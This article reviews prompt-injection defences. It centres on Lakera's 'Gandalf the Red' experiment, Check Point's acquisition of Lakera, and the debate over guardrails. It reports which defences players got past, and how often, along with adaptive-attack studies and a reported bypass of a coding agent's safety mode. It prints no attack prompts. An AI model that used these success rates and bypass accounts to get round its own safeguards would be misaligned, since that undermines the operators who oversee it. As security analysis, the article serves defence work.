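Lakera was one of several AI-security start-ups that larger firms bought in 2025. Calcalist lists three similar deals, in which Cato Networks bought Aim, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security and Tenable bought Apex. Check Point's chief executive, Nadav Zafrir, told reporters that October that he expected the company to make acquisitions at a faster pace, according to Globes' *Check Point Q3 profit jumps 73.4% due to tax settlement* (2025). In February 2026, Check Point announced three more acquisitions, including Cyata, whose software finds and helps control the AI agents running inside a company. SecurityWeek cites a Calcalist estimate of about $150 million for all three, less than Check Point had paid for Lakera alone.

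In *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, says that stand-alone prompt-injection detection is "on borrowed time" and that network gateways and the model makers' own guardrails will absorb it. He expects the lasting products to be those that control what an agent may do, and on whose behalf, while it is running. If he is right, Lakera's owners sold at a good time. Dropbox's arithmetic fits his prediction, because the more attacks an LLM resists by itself, the less a separate detector can add.

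Check Point has since renamed Lakera's products. In September 2025, ITPro and Calcalist called them Lakera Guard and Lakera Red, which tests an application before release. The sale announcement now on Check Point's website calls them Check Point AI Agent Security and Check Point AI Red Teaming, so the company evidently edited the text after the sale. In August 2026, Check Point launched an AI Network Firewall, which extends its checks on prompts and agents' actions to the firewalls customers already own (Check Point, 2026). It is unclear how much of it comes from Lakera.

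The Org, a directory of company staff, lists Haber as Check Point's vice president of AI security. No known source gives Kraft's current job. His resignation from Lakera's board doesn't show whether he still works for the company, because founders often leave the board after a takeover.

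## What has Kraft said and co-written about prompt injection, and does it hold up?

Kraft's only known public statement of his views on securing LLMs is three sentences on Lakera's company page, where it has appeared since at least April 2025 beside similar statements from Haber and Rojas-Carulla. Kraft writes that traditional security couldn't handle AI's unique challenges and that "securing AI is an AI-first problem", which requires a deep understanding of the technology. He says Lakera is therefore developing products that "think and adapt like the AI they safeguard".

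He is right that conventional methods don't work well against prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, in which an attacker slips a database command into text that a program treats as harmless data (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but LLMs offer no dependable way to separate instructions from data.

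Sam Watts, a Lakera product manager, made a fuller version of Kraft's case in a March 2025 talk for the research organisation FAR.AI. Watts said that traditional software has clearly defined inputs and known capabilities, whereas an LLM takes language as its input and nobody knows everything it can do. Lakera's answer was "We build AI to secure AI". Watts also conceded that LLMs seem vulnerable because of their architecture, and that the problem can probably be reduced but not completely solved.

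But it doesn't follow that the defence has to be AI too. Someone who understands LLMs well might decide that the best protection is an ordinary program that limits what the model can access. Much of the dispute over guardrails is about whether the defence needs to be AI.

Kraft has published almost nothing else about LLMs under his name. On Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new products, he congratulated a colleague on a Lakera browser extension that helps people avoid giving ChatGPT their personal data, and said he had been a happy user for a few days. His only known interview, on ZenML's podcast, is about computer vision, as are his two articles on testing. His only detailed work on prompt injection is a research paper with 26 authors.

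### *Gandalf the Red*

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled experiment with Lakera's password game and was presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. All 26 authors give Lakera as their affiliation. The paper lists the first three, Niklas Pfister, Václav Volhejn and Manuel Knott, as equal contributors. The rest follow in alphabetical order, except for Rojas-Carulla, who comes last, often the senior researcher's place. Kraft's position between Haber and Marco Lancini therefore doesn't show what he did, and the paper doesn't state who did what.

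Pfister and colleagues see two faults in the usual way of testing defences against prompt attacks, their preferred term for all kinds of prompt injection. Testers often replay a fixed list of old attacks, although real attackers learn from each refusal and try again. Testers also tend to overlook the legitimate users whom a strict defence blocks.

Their alternative scores attackers and users separately. It looks at whole sessions, in which one person sends a series of prompts and can learn from each answer. Security, Q, is the share of attackers who fail. Utility, R, is the share of legitimate users who get through a session without being blocked once. The developer's overall score is

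V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

where λ, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight the developer gives to users.

Suppose a strict defence has Q = 0.90 and R = 0.80, and a lenient one has Q = 0.80 and R = 0.95. At λ = 0.5, the lenient defence scores higher, 0.875 to 0.85. At λ = 0.2, which might suit a bank, the strict one scores higher, 0.88 to 0.83. They tie at λ = 0.4.

A filter's failure rate can be much higher when counted per attacker instead of per attack. If a filter stops 98% of attacks, about the rate Check Point advertises, someone who makes 50 independent attempts still has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who learns from the refusals should do better.

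Developers have to choose λ themselves, based on how common attackers are and how much damage they could do, since Q counts every break-in as equally serious. They should also look at Q and R separately, because V is a single summary score, and Kraft warns engineers in his articles on computer vision not to rely on that kind of number.

### The experiment

Between October 1 and November 7, 2024, the researchers collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 users. The game assigned each player at random to one of three tasks: a general chatbot, a program that summarises text, or a chatbot meant to discuss only wizards. It also chose one of three OpenAI models at random.

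Players began with an undefended model and then faced one with a short defensive instruction. They then faced three stronger defences in random order: a word filter, a second LLM that checked each exchange, and a long, detailed instruction. The last level combined them. In the original game, everyone met the defences in the same order, so only players who had beaten the earlier ones reached the later ones. Shuffling the three middle levels made them comparable.

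For the general chatbot, Pfister and colleagues found that the following shares of attackers failed:

| Defence | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Short instruction | 21% | 38% | 20% |
| Word filter | 52% | 66% | 43% |
| LLM checker | 15% | 56% | 39% |
| Long instruction | 82% | 88% | 93% |
| All combined | 81% | 100% | 78% |

With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the combined defence looks weaker than the long instruction alone, even though it includes that instruction. This is probably because only players who had beaten every other level reached it, so it was tested against the best attackers.

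The LLM checker's results are awkward for Kraft's claim that AI should guard AI. In this task, it stopped fewer players than the word filter did, whichever model they faced. Pfister and colleagues call it unexpectedly weak and suggest that the checker and the chatbot were vulnerable to the same attacks because both ran on the same model. The checker did much better in the summarising task, where it stopped 88% of players with GPT-4o-mini and 82% with GPT-4. The researchers also put more work into the long instruction than into the checker, and warn against using the results to rank types of defence. Lakera Guard might avoid the shared weakness because it runs on Lakera's own models, but the experiment didn't test it.

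### Narrow tasks, layers and session limits

Narrower tasks were generally harder to attack, and the general chatbot was the easiest target with every model. Players beat an average of 1.50 to 1.95 levels against it, depending on the model, compared with 1.12 to 1.81 against the wizard chatbot and 1.01 to 1.28 against the summariser.

The pattern reversed at the combined level. Of the players who reached it, 2.9% beat it in the general task, compared with 6.3% for the summariser and 6.4% for the wizard chatbot. This may be another effect of selection. Only 6.3% of the summariser's players got past all three middle levels, against 24.4% in the general task, so the summariser players who remained were probably more skilled. The details of the defences also differed between tasks, so the narrower task may not fully explain the earlier results.

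To test whether the three middle defences caught the same attacks, the researchers took the last prompt from each session at those levels. They left out the summariser, where refusals were hard to recognise, and dropped prompts that the short instruction already stopped. They ran the rest against all three. Only 14.5% of the attacks were caught by all three defences, while about 87% were caught by at least one. This is a good argument for combining defences that work in different ways.

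However, the combined defences also blocked some legitimate requests. The researchers wrote 60 such requests that a defence might wrongly flag as attacks, such as a question about how to protect a password. Blocking a message when any one defence flagged it rejected about 38% of them. Blocking only when all three flagged it rejected about 1%, but let 85% of the attacks through. A rule between these two often worked best. On 1,000 requests more typical of chatbot use, the game's combined level wrongly blocked about 2% with the two newer models and 11% with GPT-3.5.

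The 87% would probably be lower against a real attacker, because players wrote these prompts to beat one defence and would have adapted them if they had faced all three. Replaying the prompts is a fixed test of the kind that Pfister and colleagues criticise. However, players could adapt at the combined level, and their low success rate there also supports using layers.

The researchers then studied successful sessions in which the final prompt got past all three defences. The defences had flagged earlier prompts from many of these players. Combining the defences and ending a session after three flagged prompts would have stopped 75% of these attacks.

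Session limits affect legitimate users too. If a defence wrongly flags each message with probability p, and the session ends at the T-th flag, a user who sends L messages avoids being cut off with probability

Σ C(L, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴸ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to T − 1

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages out of L. Take ten messages and a limit of three flags. At p = 0.02, roughly the rate for typical requests with the newer models, fewer than one user in a thousand would be cut off. At p = 0.3, a realistic rate for the tricky requests, about 62% would be. A limit that suits a recipe assistant could be intolerable on an IT help desk, where people ask about passwords all day.

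The 75% also comes from replayed sessions. The players had no reason to avoid being flagged, and a real attacker could start a new session. The limit should work better where a new account costs money or requires proof of identity.

Instructions to the model shortened GPT-4's answers to ordinary requests, typically by about 15% with the long instruction and about 2% with the short one, compared with no defence. The shorter answers may be just as good, but R counts only blocked requests, so it would not reflect any loss of quality.

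It is uncertain how far the findings apply beyond the game. Every player was trying to get a password and typed their attacks directly, though the summarising task imitated attacks hidden in documents. Newer models have replaced the three in the experiment. For the first three weeks, one level's instructions contained a wrong password alongside the right one. The researchers believe this made little difference but didn't investigate.

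The dataset's size is also less impressive than it looks. About 246,000 of the prompts are unique, but unique prompts can use the same trick in different words. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left AI agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may just repeat one attack. This is a reason to be cautious about the tens of millions of attacks Lakera advertises.

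### Do guardrails work?

Willison objects to guardrails because an attacker needs to succeed only once. He writes that stopping "95% of attacks", as vendors boast of doing, is a failing grade in web security. He worries most about agents that can read private data, receive text from strangers and send information out. He advises against giving an agent all three abilities.

Sander Schulhoff, who ran an early prompt-injection competition called HackAPrompt, goes further in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, arguing that guardrails don't work and make their buyers overconfident. One of his arguments is that there are so many possible prompts that a filter with a 99% success rate still misses an astronomical number. That is true but not decisive, because attackers can't try them all either, and a filter's usefulness depends on how quickly they find one that works. His stronger argument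 is that vendors test guardrails on attacks written for other systems, which makes the products look better than they are. Schulhoff sells security courses and red teaming, so he has a commercial interest in the dispute, as Lakera does.

Research supports Kraft on testing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), which Schulhoff co-wrote, found that none of 12 defences held up against strong attackers who adapted to them. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. That experiment used a small open model, Qwen3-4B, so the figure may not apply to stronger models.

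Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proved that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them. Vassilev (2025) adapted the proof from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) notes that an attacker still has to find the prompt, and the theorem doesn't show how hard that is.

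The best argument for guardrails is that they make attacks harder. According to Digital Watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences*, NIST sees the aim as making attacks more difficult and costly, with continual testing and updates. This fits Kraft's view that defences need to adapt. *Gandalf the Red* offers some evidence that defences increase the effort an attack takes. In the general task with GPT-4, successful players needed an average of 1.4 prompts against the undefended model and about 87 against the combined defence, though few players got that far.

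Needing 87 attempts may deter a casual visitor, but a program can make that many in minutes. Schulhoff reports that people in his live challenges kept going even when guardrails slowed them down. Layered defenses and session limits are therefore most useful when the operator can also detect and ban repeat attackers.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against a program that refined its attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a check in ordinary application code, which inspected each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This counts against the idea that a defence has to use AI. But a simple check isn't guaranteed to work, since between 34% and 57% of players in the general task got past Gandalf's word filter,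 which also checked answers for the password.

Schulhoff agrees with half of Kraft's statement. He considers AI security very different from traditional security because "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain", and he thinks companies need someone who understands AI deeply. But for protection he recommends established methods, such as restricting an application's access to data and running its code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. In the Lenny's Podcast episode *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, he argued for combining expertise in AI and traditional security. For an agent that handles private data, this seems better than relying on a guardrail alone.

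The models have also become harder to attack. Willison reported in June 2026 that about 6,000 attempts had failed to extract a secret from an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. In August he wrote about a test, commissioned by Anthropic, of its newer models in Claude Code, a programming agent, with a safety feature called auto mode switched on. None of the 720 attacks succeeded, but he wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to bypass auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Willison accepted that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, since the model never treated a stranger's text as an instruction. He still agreed with Rehberger's advice to run such agents in a sandbox, with limited network access and no access to passwords.
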